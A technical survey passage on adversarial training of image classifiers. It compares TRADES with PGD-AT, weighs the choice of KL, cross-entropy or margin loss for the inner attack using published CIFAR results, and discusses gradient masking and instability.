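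for any positive $\lambda$. The label does not appear on the right-hand side, which compares the network's score on the perturbed image with its own score on the clean one. Together, the two bounds limit how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, for any two-class data and any classifier.

Zhang and colleagues also construct cases where the combined bound is almost exact, so no tighter bound of this form holds for all data. They checked the bound on real images with a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s, and its two sides differed by less than 0.007 for every $\lambda$ they tried. This was an easy test, since the network's robust accuracy was above 99 percent.

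### From the bound to the KL loss

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with cross-entropy, a step that they call heuristic. In the form now in common use, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\beta\,\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big],\qquad \beta=1/\lambda.$$

The original formula uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions instead of KL. The two losses differ by the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The attack cannot change the clean prediction, so it finds the same perturbations with either loss. The choice matters for the weight update, which can change the clean prediction. If a perturbation changes the answer, the cross-entropy between the predictions is at least $\log 2$, so it bounds the boundary error as the theory requires. KL can be close to zero even when the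 answer changes. For example, if a network gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on the clean image and 0.49 on the perturbed one, its answer changes but the KL is only 0.0008.

Moving from two classes to several also changes the attacker's objective. In the two-class bound, the attacker always pushes the score away from the network's prediction on the clean input, which is equivalent to a cross-entropy attack with that prediction as the label. By contrast, KL increases when the output changes in either direction, even if the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. The theorem therefore supports a label-free attack, but not KL in particular.

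The KL loss also depends on the order of the two predictions. TRADES weights each class by its clean probability, so the loss is large when the perturbation removes probability from a class that the network had considered likely. Zhang and colleagues also allow the reverse order. In the earlier example where the true class rises from 0.6 to 0.99, reversing the order would cut the loss from 1.18 to 0.46, while a fall to 0.4 would give 0.08 in either order. The attack would therefore have less incentive to choose the harmless perturbation under the reverse order.

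Because the KL gradient is zero at the clean image, the attack adds Gaussian noise before its first step. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, whereas PGD-AT's random start can shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction. As in the two-class example, the noise determines the direction of the first step.

### The weight β

The coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the whole KL term, so it does not change the signs of the attack's gradient. It affects only the weight update, where it sets the importance of stable predictions relative to correct answers on clean images. In the stripe example, a very small $\beta$ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large $\beta$ leads to the constant classifier.

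Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. Four of them show the pattern, in percent:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18 points. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

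On a larger network, $\beta=1$ gave 88.64 percent clean accuracy and 49.14 percent robust accuracy, while $\beta=6$ gave 84.92 and 56.61 percent. The $\beta=6$ network was considerably more robust than the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues, but much of that lead disappeared once Rice and colleagues stopped PGD-AT early.

### What the KL attack offers the learner

The clean cross-entropy term in the TRADES objective does not depend on the perturbation, so an attack that maximises the KL term maximises the whole objective. TRADES is then a single min-max problem, like PGD-AT, and Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed during the weight update, with the same reservations about real networks and inexact attacks as for PGD-AT. With a cross-entropy or margin attack, the weight update would lower the KL at a perturbation where the KL may be far from its maximum.

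Matching the losses does not buy a better guarantee on errors, however. Suppose that a perturbation can change the answer on an image that the network classifies correctly, and let $p$ be the clean probability of the true class. If $p$ is below one half, the clean cross-entropy alone is at least 0.69. Otherwise the perturbation must bring that probability down to one half or less, and the KL is then at least $\log 2-h(p)$, where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. The two terms together come to at least

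$$-\log p+\log 2-h(p),$$

whose lowest value is 0.41, at $p\approx0.78$. So for any number of classes and any $\beta\ge1$, the robust error is at most the TRADES objective divided by 0.41. An average objective of 0.2 would limit the robust error to 48 percent, compared with 29 percent for the same value of the PGD-AT objective. But exact cross-entropy and margin attacks would also end where the true-class probability is one half or lower, so the same bound holds for them. It comes from the outer loss.

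The KL attack and penalty need only the network's predictions, not labels, which is useful when labels are scarce. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can therefore improve the estimate of the KL term. This advantage matters less in recipes that use generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a generator that produces images of a requested class, so every image came with a label. Some of those labels may be wrong, which would affect the clean cross-entropy but not the KL attack.

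TRADES also lets a developer trade clean accuracy against robustness through $\beta$ while keeping the budget at 8/255. PGD-AT trains only on perturbed images, and its main control over clean accuracy is the budget.

### Images that the network already gets wrong

The KL term pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one even when the clean one is wrong. Suppose that the first of three classes is true, the network's clean prediction is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the attack can reach (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) or (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The KL loss is 0.090 at the first output, which corrects the mistake, and 0.029 at the second, which makes it worse. The attack maximizes the loss, so it produces the first output. The weight update then lowers the true class's score on the perturbed image and raises the wrong class's score, which moves the prediction back towards the original mistake.

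The update also does some good, because the KL term's gradient passes through the clean prediction too and, in this example, raises the true class's score on the clean image. The clean cross-entropy pushes the same way, with a weight of 0.7 on the true-class logit against 0.18 from the KL term at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=6$ the KL term pushes strongly in opposite directions on the two nearly identical images, with weights of about 1.1 and 1.2.

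The problem arises in the derivation, because the boundary error counts only correctly classified images, while the smooth bound penalizes every image near the boundary. A misclassified image already counts in the natural error, so the decomposition doesn't require its prediction to stay stable.

Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* and propose a remedy. They ranked test images by how well an adversarially trained network classified them, and found that as the attack got stronger, accuracy fell faster on the half the network classified worse. This shows that hard images are more fragile, but not that matching predictions made them more fragile.

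Their remedy gives the learner a better prediction to match. An inverse adversarial example is an image perturbed to lower the classification loss, here by up to 4/255, so that the network becomes more likely to get it right. The learner minimises

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(\hat x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\check p\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the adversarial image, $\check p$ is the prediction on the inverse example and $\lambda$ is now the weight on the KL term. To save time, all images of a class share one inverse perturbation, which the method updates with a single gradient step per batch. It also averages $\check p$ over epochs. The attack that produces $\hat x$ is ordinary ten-step PGD with the label.

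Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Dataset | TRADES | Inverse adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.45 / 48.88 | 85.01 / 49.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.36 / 23.14 | 59.55 / 25.73 |
| SVHN | 90.63 / 52.62 | 93.28 / 52.45 |

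Clean accuracy improved everywhere, but robust accuracy improved clearly only on CIFAR-100, where the TRADES network misclassifies almost half of the clean test images. That fits the objection, which should matter most where mistakes are common. The robust gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.2 points and depends on the added components. With a separate inverse example for each image and no averaging, robust accuracy was 48.33 percent, below TRADES. Networks trained at 8/255 were also less robust than TRADES to larger perturbations, although the method did better than TRADES when both were trained with larger budgets.

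Compared with TRADES, the new method replaces the KL loss in the attack with a label-based loss, moves the cross-entropy term from clean to adversarial images, and changes the prediction to match. Any of these changes could explain the gains, so these results do not isolate the effect of misclassified images.

### Unstable runs

A second weakness of the KL attack appears only in some training runs. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs with ten-step KL attacks at the usual budget. They selected each network's checkpoint by its ten-step PGD accuracy on validation images, then tested it with AutoAttack. They called a run unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher than its accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

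Their default setting was CIFAR-100 with $\beta=3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. Of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, seven were unstable. An ordinary run and an unstable one compare as follows, in percent:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

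A researcher who looked only at clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable network, which is about half as robust. Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy more than any of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks did, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed.

On CIFAR-100, instability depended strongly on $\beta$, batch size and learning rate. With $\beta=1$, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate tested. With $\beta=3$, all ten were unstable at a batch size of 128, but none were at 512, or at 128 with the learning rate lowered to 0.01. With $\beta=6$, at most one run in ten was unstable. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where at a batch size of 256 one run in six was unstable with $\beta=1$ and none with $\beta=3$ or 6. Most of these runs used a constant learning rate, which is unusual, but all three CIFAR-100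 runs with $\beta=1$ and a conventional schedule were also unstable.

To follow the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a measure of how far an attack is from finishing:

$$c(\hat x)=\max_{x'}\ \big\langle x'-\hat x,\ \nabla\ell(\hat x)\big\rangle .$$

This measure is how much the loss would still rise within the box if it kept its slope at the attack's end point $\hat x$. It is zero when the attack has reached the best corner or a flat point. In the most closely studied unstable run, the measure rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD accuracy barely moved. The norm of the KL term's weight gradient spiked in several batches of that epoch, while the norm of the clean cross-entropy's weight gradient stayed fairly steady.

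In some epochs the network also classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has overfitted to the KL attack, so that gradient attacks can't easily produce large differences between predictions. A simpler explanation for the higher accuracy is that when the network misclassifies an image, the perturbation that changes its prediction most may be one that corrects it. That would not explain the jagged loss surfaces they plotted for the unstable networks, so gradient masking probably plays a part as well.

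Some runs recovered without help, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one run, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142, the measure fell almost to zero in the same epoch, and the weight gradients shrank in the next epoch. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update that moved the network out of the region where its gradients were misleading.

Their proposed fix imitates this recovery. After each epoch they compute the measure on validation images, and if it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a checkpoint above the threshold. On the unstable seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9 to 20.0 percent, about the same as the 20.1 percent of the ordinary runs, while clean accuracy fell from 54.2 to 52.9 percent. The method restores robust accuracy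 with little loss of clean accuracy, though this comparison covers a single setting on one dataset.

The main experiments vary the seed and the settings but always combine the KL attack with the KL outer term, so they don't show which of the two causes the instability. In an appendix, Li and colleagues partly separate them by keeping the outer loss and replacing the KL attack with ten-step PGD that uses the label. The instability disappeared, with 24.2 percent accuracy under PGD and 20.0 under AutoAttack. The KL outer term alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem in that setting, although their main explanation attributes much of the problem to it. Clean accuracy also fell to 50.3 percent, 3.2 points below the ordinary TRADES runs, with the same robustness. So when training stays stable, the KL attack preserves more clean accuracy in this setting.

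They did not test the opposite combination, a KL attack with PGD-AT's outer loss, so it remains unknown whether the attack alone can cause instability. Adversarial logit pairing, an older method, uses the label to generate attacks and penalises the distance between clean and perturbed logits. Researchers abandoned it because it masked gradients, so a label-based attack evidently does not make every penalty of this kind safe.

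### What the leading recipes use

The strongest CIFAR-10 training recipes of 2025 and 2026 build on TRADES. They follow a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, now called DM-AT, which adds millions of images generated by a diffusion model to the training data. Wang and colleagues used TRADES with $\beta=5$ and reached 70.69 percent under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues kept the TRADES loss, the same $\beta$ and ten attack steps, and reached 74 percent with 300 million generated images.

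Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call DM-AT the state-of-the-art framework and list a 2025 recipe by Wu and colleagues among the methods that use it. That recipe trains a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and reaches 71.31 percent. Huang and colleagues raise this to 72.03 percent by adding a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) also follows the TRADES protocol and adds diffusion-generated images.

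The inner loss is harder to determine than the outer one. TRADES as Zhang and colleagues define it includes a KL attack, so a recipe that adopts the whole method attacks with KL. Bartoldson and colleagues and Huang and colleagues name TRADES as the loss, but both write their attack equation with cross-entropy in a general introduction to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues name TRADES as their framework and list its settings without specifying a separate loss for the attack. KL is the most likely inner loss in all of these recipes, but their descriptions would also fit a cross-entropy attack with the TRADES outer loss.

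In any case, their success is weak evidence for the KL attack, because none of their gains came from comparing one inner loss with another. Wang and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 66.11 to 70.69 percent by replacing the image generator and keeping almost the same training pipeline. Bartoldson and colleagues gained three more points by choosing better model and dataset sizes and using more computation.

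The recipes also avoid the settings where Li and colleagues found instability. The recipes use $\beta=5$ on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues use batches of 1,024 or 2,048 images. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step margin attack tends to be only about one point higher than under AutoAttack. In the unstable CIFAR-100 run above, PGD accuracy was 18 points too high.

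## What changed when only the inner loss was changed

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues varied the inner loss on its own. They trained the same network with cross-entropy, KL and margin attacks, pairing each attack with the outer losses of both PGD-AT and TRADES. The developers of the leading recipes did not run this comparison, so their results cannot show which inner loss works best.

### Six combinations of losses

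Three inner losses and two outer losses make six combinations. Two of them are the standard methods, PGD-AT with a cross-entropy attack and TRADES with a KL attack. Gowal and colleagues had reason to try the margin loss, because Uesato and colleagues had found in 2018 that it makes attacks converge faster.

Gowal and colleagues used a WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers, ten times the usual width and 36 million parameters. The attack took ten PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. They trained each combination once on CIFAR-10 alone, for 200 epochs, and once with 500,000 extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The extra images had no human labels, so a separate classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images labeled them. The cross-entropy and margin attacks on those images therefore relied on guessed labels, while the KL attack needed none.

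For each setting they trained two networks and stopped both early. They kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images under a 40-step PGD attack. They then tested it on the full test set in two ways. The weaker test was a 40-step PGD attack on the margin. The stronger test ran three attacks in sequence:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with five restarts of 100 steps.
- APGD on the DLR loss, with five restarts of 100 steps.
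- MultiTargeted, which attacks the margin towards chosen wrong classes, with ten restarts of 200 steps.

This sequence leaves out the other two AutoAttack components, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack, but its estimates for two published networks were within 0.06 points of those on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

The results are below, in percent. "Weaker" and "stronger" are robust accuracy under the two tests.

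| Outer loss | Inner loss | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Weaker, CIFAR-10 only | Weaker, extra images | Stronger, CIFAR-10 only | Stronger, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 90.93 | 53.87 | 61.46 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| PGD-AT | KL | 88.21 | 91.86 | 50.67 | 59.49 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| PGD-AT | Margin | 85.12 | 90.01 | 54.72 | 61.53 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
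| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 89.12 | 54.19 | 61.25 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 88.36 | 53.85 | 61.11 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 86.88 | 54.47 | 61.37 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

To measure run-to-run noise, Gowal and colleagues trained the PGD-AT baseline ten times. Robust accuracy under the stronger test varied by ±0.23 points without the extra images and ±0.25 with them. If those figures are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about a third of a point, so a gap below about 0.7 points could easily be chance. They did not repeat the other five combinations ten times, and those may be noisier. Li and colleagues found that KL attacks produced very different networks from one random seed to the next, though mostly on CIFAR-100.

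### How the attack and the outer loss interact

Under PGD-AT, cross-entropy was the best inner loss. Without extra images, it beat the margin loss by 2.0 points and KL by 2.3. With extra images, it beat the margin loss by 3.2 points and KL by 1.5. All four gaps are several times larger than the noise.

The choice of inner loss mattered less under TRADES than under PGD-AT. The gap between the best and worst was 1.5 points without extra images, compared with 2.3 under PGD-AT, and 1.6 points with them, compared with 3.2. The best attack on CIFAR-10 alone was cross-entropy, which led KL by 0.85 points, and this lead is probably real. With the extra images, KL was best, but its lead of 0.47 points over cross-entropy is small enough to be noise, so it is safer to call the two about equally good in that setting.

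If the KL attack does improve relative to the cross-entropy attack with extra data, one possible reason is wrong labels, which misdirect a cross-entropy attack but don't affect a KL attack. The study provides little evidence for this. Label smoothing, which spreads some of the target probability over the other classes, should reduce the effect of wrong labels, but it brought no improvement when Gowal and colleagues applied it to the extra images in PGD-AT.

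The grid also tests the argument for using the same loss to generate the attack and to update the weights. If the argument holds, PGD-AT should work best with a cross-entropy attack and TRADES with a KL attack, since each would then train on perturbations chosen to maximise its own loss. PGD-AT did work best with cross-entropy in both data settings. TRADES worked best with KL when trained with the extra images, though the difference may be noise. It did not when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A mismatch between the two losses is therefore not always harmful, and it did the most damage in PGD-AT, which trains only on perturbed images.

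TRADES and PGD-AT differ in both losses, so the usual comparison between them mixes two effects. On CIFAR-10 alone, standard TRADES scored 1.11 points higher in robust accuracy than standard PGD-AT. Switching PGD-AT to the TRADES outer loss while keeping the cross-entropy attack raised robust accuracy by 1.96 points, and then switching the attack to KL lowered it by 0.85. With the extra images, TRADES had an advantage of 1.04 points, with 0.57 from the outer loss and 0.47 from the attack.

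### A KL attack with PGD-AT's outer loss

Pairing the KL attack with PGD-AT gave the highest clean accuracy in each data setting. On CIFAR-10 alone, clean accuracy was 88.21 percent, 3.4 points above the baseline, and robust accuracy was 2.3 points below it. The 3.4-point gain is large even though clean accuracy is noisier than robust accuracy, with a spread of ±1.20 points over the ten baseline runs. With the extra images, the KL attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points.

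Weakening the attack has a similar effect. In a separate experiment, Gowal and colleagues varied the number of cross-entropy steps in PGD-AT. Without extra images, four steps gave 87.98 percent clean and 47.91 percent robust accuracy, almost the same as ten KL steps. So when the model is trained to minimise cross-entropy, a ten-step KL attack may be roughly equivalent to a four-step cross-entropy attack. This fits how the KL loss works, because a KL attack can end at an image where the true class has gained probability, and training on such an image does little to correct the model's errors.

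With the extra images, KL compares more favorably with cross-entropy. Four cross-entropy steps gave 91.80 percent clean and 55.49 percent robust accuracy, and ten KL steps gave 91.86 and 56.89 percent. The KL network is 1.4 points more robust at nearly the same clean accuracy, although its attack takes more than twice as many steps.

Under TRADES, the cross-entropy attack gave slightly higher clean accuracy than the KL attack, by 0.3 points without extra images and 0.8 with them. But Li and colleagues found that the KL attack preserved more clean accuracy than a label-based one on CIFAR-100. Their smaller network, the dataset's 100 classes or their use of $\beta=3$ could account for the difference. Nobody appears to have run the full grid on CIFAR-100.

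### The masking gap

Every network lost some robust accuracy between the weaker test and the stronger one. The networks trained on margin attacks lost far more than the others, as these losses in percentage points make clear:

| Inner loss | PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 only | PGD-AT, extra images | TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | TRADES, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.07 | 3.05 | 1.43 | 2.27 |
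| KL | 2.14 | 2.60 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| Margin | 5.93 | 6.35 | 3.19 | 3.55 |

The largest drop, from 61.53 to 55.18 percent, was for the margin-trained network in PGD-AT with extra images. Gowal and colleagues take the excess drop as a sign of gradient masking and note that it is strongest in PGD-AT and milder under TRADES.

The drops are large enough to reverse the order of the methods. Under the weaker test, 40-step margin PGD, the margin was the best inner loss in all four groups (two outer losses, each with and without extra images). Under the stronger test, it was the worst in three groups and second-worst, by a quarter of a point, in the fourth. Of the six networks trained with extra images, the margin-trained PGD-AT network scored highest under the weaker test and lowest under the stronger one.

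The weaker test also hides most of the differences between methods. With extra images, five of the six networks scored between 61.11 and 61.53 percent under it, but between 55.18 and 59.45 percent under the stronger test.

The way Gowal and colleagues selected checkpoints may have made the margin loss look worse than it had to. They used a 40-step PGD attack, which overestimates the robustness of margin-trained networks. If masking developed gradually, they could have passed over an earlier, more robust checkpoint in favour of a later, more masked one. Selecting with a stronger attack would show how much of the two-to-three-point deficit comes from this, but they did not run that comparison.

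A large gap between two gradient attacks is also only indirect evidence of masking. The network may have learned to resist the particular attack it trained on, while its gradients remain useful to other attacks. Square Attack could help separate these cases, but the stronger test did not include it. Either way, the true robustness of the margin-trained networks could be lower than the 48.79 and 55.18 percent measured in the stronger test.

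### How large the effects are

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks, varying many other parts of the recipe with the same test procedure. Their results put the inner loss in proportion. Each figure is the change in robust accuracy under the stronger test, in percentage points:

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | Extra images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT: KL attack instead of cross-entropy | −2.27 | −1.52 |
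| PGD-AT: margin attack instead of cross-entropy | −2.01 | −3.23 |
| TRADES: cross-entropy attack instead of KL | +0.85 | −0.47 |
| TRADES: margin attack instead of KL | −0.63 | −1.63 |
| PGD-AT: 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| PGD-AT: training budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| PGD-AT: averaging the weights over training | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| PGD-AT: WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.11 | +2.49 |

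An unconventional inner loss produced only one clear gain, 0.85 points for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. That is smaller than the gain from weight averaging and close to the gain from a larger training budget. The drops from unconventional inner losses were larger. Pairing PGD-AT with a margin attack lost about as many points as moving to a network with five times the parameters gained. Extra images had the largest effect in the table, adding 7.6 points to the PGD-AT baseline.

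Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the average at test time. Gowal and colleagues tried nine decay rates and found that the gain depended on the rate. Without extra images, the three fastest decays gave slightly lower robust accuracy than no averaging. They also found that averaging keeps robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact choice of checkpoint matters less.

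On CIFAR-10 alone, a ten percent larger attack budget helped TRADES about as much as switching to cross-entropy attacks. Standard TRADES, which uses KL attacks, reached 52.80 percent robust accuracy when trained at 8.8/255, while TRADES with cross-entropy attacks at 8/255 reached 52.76 percent. Both gains vanished with the extra images, where the larger budget lowered robust accuracy by 0.24 points. The reason may be that standard TRADES trains on slightly weak attacks on the small dataset, and that a larger budget and a label-based attack both correct this. Nobody has tested whether using both changes together would add their gains.

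For their final models, Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, a much larger network and a smoother activation function. They kept the KL attack from Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES even for the models trained without extra data, where cross-entropy did better in their own grid. The remaining gap between the attacks was evidently too small to influence the design. The final models reached 57.20 percent accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.88 percent with them.

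### Misclassified images

The effects of the inner and outer losses may also depend on the image. Wang, Zou and colleagues, who proposed MART in 2020, took the training images that the network misclassifies before any attack and varied either the attack or the outer loss on them. Varying the attack had a negligible effect on final robustness, while varying the outer loss had a large one. MART therefore gives the KL term more weight on images to which the network assigns a low true-class probability.

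The choice of attack may have mattered so little on these images because the model misclassifies them even without an attack. A stronger attack can only raise a loss that is already large. On a correctly classified image near the decision boundary, the choice of attack determines whether the model misclassifies the image during training.

The MART experiment is not direct evidence about inner losses, however, because it concerns only one subset of the training images. The finding that the details of the attack hardly matter for those images may not hold for the others, or for KL attacks, which can end up correcting a misclassified image.

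Gowal and colleagues trained the complete MART method, and it beat PGD-AT only without extra images. On CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 51.93 percent accuracy under the stronger test, level with standard TRADES and 1.1 points above PGD-AT. With the extra images, it reached 58.25 percent, slightly below PGD-AT. One large MART network also scored more than ten points lower under the stronger test than under 20-step PGD. Changing how training treats misclassified images can therefore cause masking too, even without a margin attack.

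### Newer evidence

Later work has rarely isolated the inner loss as cleanly. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) comes close with an ablation that replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss when generating attacks. The paper plots the cross-entropy loss around a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test image along the sign of the gradient and a random direction. The surface was slightly flatter after training with the margin attack, and the difference was larger with one attack step than with several.

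Like the grid, this result gives the margin little advantage in multi-step training. It is otherwise weak evidence for the margin. A loss surface can be flat around an image because the network is robust there or because the softmax has saturated, and only accuracy under strong attacks, which these plots don't show, would tell the two apart. The stronger effect in single-step training is plausible, though, because a margin gradient does not spread its one step over several rival classes.

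Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, changed the source of the attack's reference prediction. They train two networks together on CIFAR-10: a WRN-34-10, which is the target that they want to make robust, and a smaller ResNet-18, which acts as a guide. The outer loss trains the guide on clean images and pulls the target's predictions on perturbed images towards the guide's clean predictions. Their attack climbs a KL loss between the target's prediction on the perturbed image, $p(x')$, and the guide's prediction on the clean image, $g(x)$:

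$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,g(x)\big)=\sum_i p_i(x')\log\frac{p_i(x')}{g_i(x)}.$$

The attack in TRADES differs in two ways. It uses the target's own clean prediction as the reference, and it puts the clean prediction first in the KL. Differentiating the loss of Liu and colleagues with respect to the logit $z_i$ gives that logit's weight in the attack,

$$p_i(x')\Big(\log\frac{p_i(x')}{g_i(x)}-\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

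Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and on the clean image the guide predicts (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and the target predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The new attack's weights at the clean image are then −0.43, 0.34 and 0.09. A cross-entropy attack with the correct label would have weights of −0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and the TRADES attack's weights would all be zero. The new attack therefore starts out much like a cross-entropy attack when the guide is right and more confident than the target. When the guide is less confident than the target, the first step can instead raise the true class's score.

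The ablation by Liu and colleagues keeps the outer loss fixed and adds the new attack. This lowered the target model's clean accuracy from 86.00 to 85.68 percent and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.04 to 54.65 percent. The gain of 0.61 points is about as large as the effect that Gowal and colleagues found for cross-entropy attacks in TRADES on the same data. Changing the weights on the terms of the outer loss had a much larger effect, moving AutoAttack accuracy between 51.69 and 54.04 percent. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the gain is suggestive at best. Both attacks use KL, so the experiment isolates the effect of the reference prediction and the order of the arguments to KL, and does not compare KL with cross-entropy or the margin.

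*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can devise new machine-learning methods. In one of its 140 tasks, an agent may rewrite the attack and the outer loss of adversarial training, while the networks, the optimiser and the test attacks stay fixed. The agent sees working code for PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and two other baselines, and the benchmark scores its method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

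The entry by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, is the only one of five that uses the logit margin explicitly. Its attack maximises

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}+\log\big(1+e^{M}\big),$$

where $M$ is the margin. The second term is what cross-entropy would be if the true class and its strongest rival were the only two classes. Its gradient adds weight $e^M/(1+e^M)$ to the strongest rival's lead and nothing to the others. In the example with ten logits, where the true class has 3.8 and the strongest rival 3.6, that rival's share of the push rises from 62 to about 79 percent. The attack is thus a compromise between cross-entropy, which spreads its effort, and the margin, which concentrates it.

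This inner loss would be interesting to test by itself, but the entry combines it with a new outer loss. The outer loss consists of clean cross-entropy, a second cross-entropy towards a blend of the label and the clean prediction, and a margin penalty, and it gives more weight to images the network is unsure about. Lyu and colleagues quote the code but report no score or ablation for this entry, so there is no evidence here that the idea works.

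The entry by Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus used a TRADES-style KL attack. It was the best of the five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the worst on MNIST. Its outer loss was also new, combining clean cross-entropy with adversarial cross-entropy and KL terms that are weighted more heavily on images the network misclassifies under attack. The expert who assessed the entry attributes the difference in results between datasets to that weighting. The ranking is weak evidence about KL attacks because the five entries differ in both their inner and outer losses.

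### Why BETA-AT's results look different

Robey and colleagues trained with margin attacks too, and they reported robustness comparable to standard methods and very little robust overfitting. In the grid, the margin attack cost PGD-AT two to three points. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Gowal and colleagues | Robey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Margin attack in training | One attack, which follows the strongest rival at each step | Nine attacks, one for each wrong class, with the best kept |
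| Gradient computations per batch, ten steps | 11 | 91 |
| Network | WRN-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Tests | Three attacks with restarts, where one success counts as an error | 40-step PGD, ten-step BETA and APGD, each reported separately |
| Checkpoint | Best on held-out images | Best on held-out images, and last |

The studies disagree less than they first seem to, because the clearest advantage of BETA-AT is at the last checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues stopped every run early, so they never measured robustness there. At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT and PGD-AT were within a point of each other. The difference that still needs explaining is that a margin attack was roughly neutral in one study and harmful in the other.

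The tests could account for much of it. In the grid, the margin loss beat cross-entropy in PGD-AT by 0.85 points on the weaker test but trailed it by 2.01 points on the stronger one. Robey and colleagues tested BETA-AT with attacks of intermediate strength and did not combine them image by image. If a stronger test lowered ten-step BETA-AT by even one point relative to PGD-AT, it would fall behind PGD-AT at the best checkpoint.

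The other likely cause is the design of the attack. A single margin attack follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so the network has only one path to defend and may learn to make it misleading. Nine attacks, each aimed at a different class, are harder to mislead all at once. MultiTargeted, the margin attack in Gowal and colleagues' stronger test, uses the same idea. In effect, BETA-AT trains on a short version of this attack, which Gowal and colleagues used only for testing. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their result about the margin resembles a theorem in the 2019 paper on MultiTargeted, though that theorem held only for linear classifiers.

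Extra computation alone is a less likely explanation, at least for early-stopped networks. In the grid study, raising the number of cross-entropy steps from 10 to 16 gained half a point, and each increase had gained less than the one before. But adding steps is different from running more attacks, and Gowal and colleagues did not try several targets or restarts during training.

Network size may matter as well. A WRN-28-10 is much larger than a ResNet-18 and may have more capacity to learn masked gradients. Gowal and colleagues report only one extreme case of masking for MART, in their largest network, which had 267 million parameters and was trained with extra images. This is only weak evidence for an effect of size, because they do not report margin-trained networks of different sizes.

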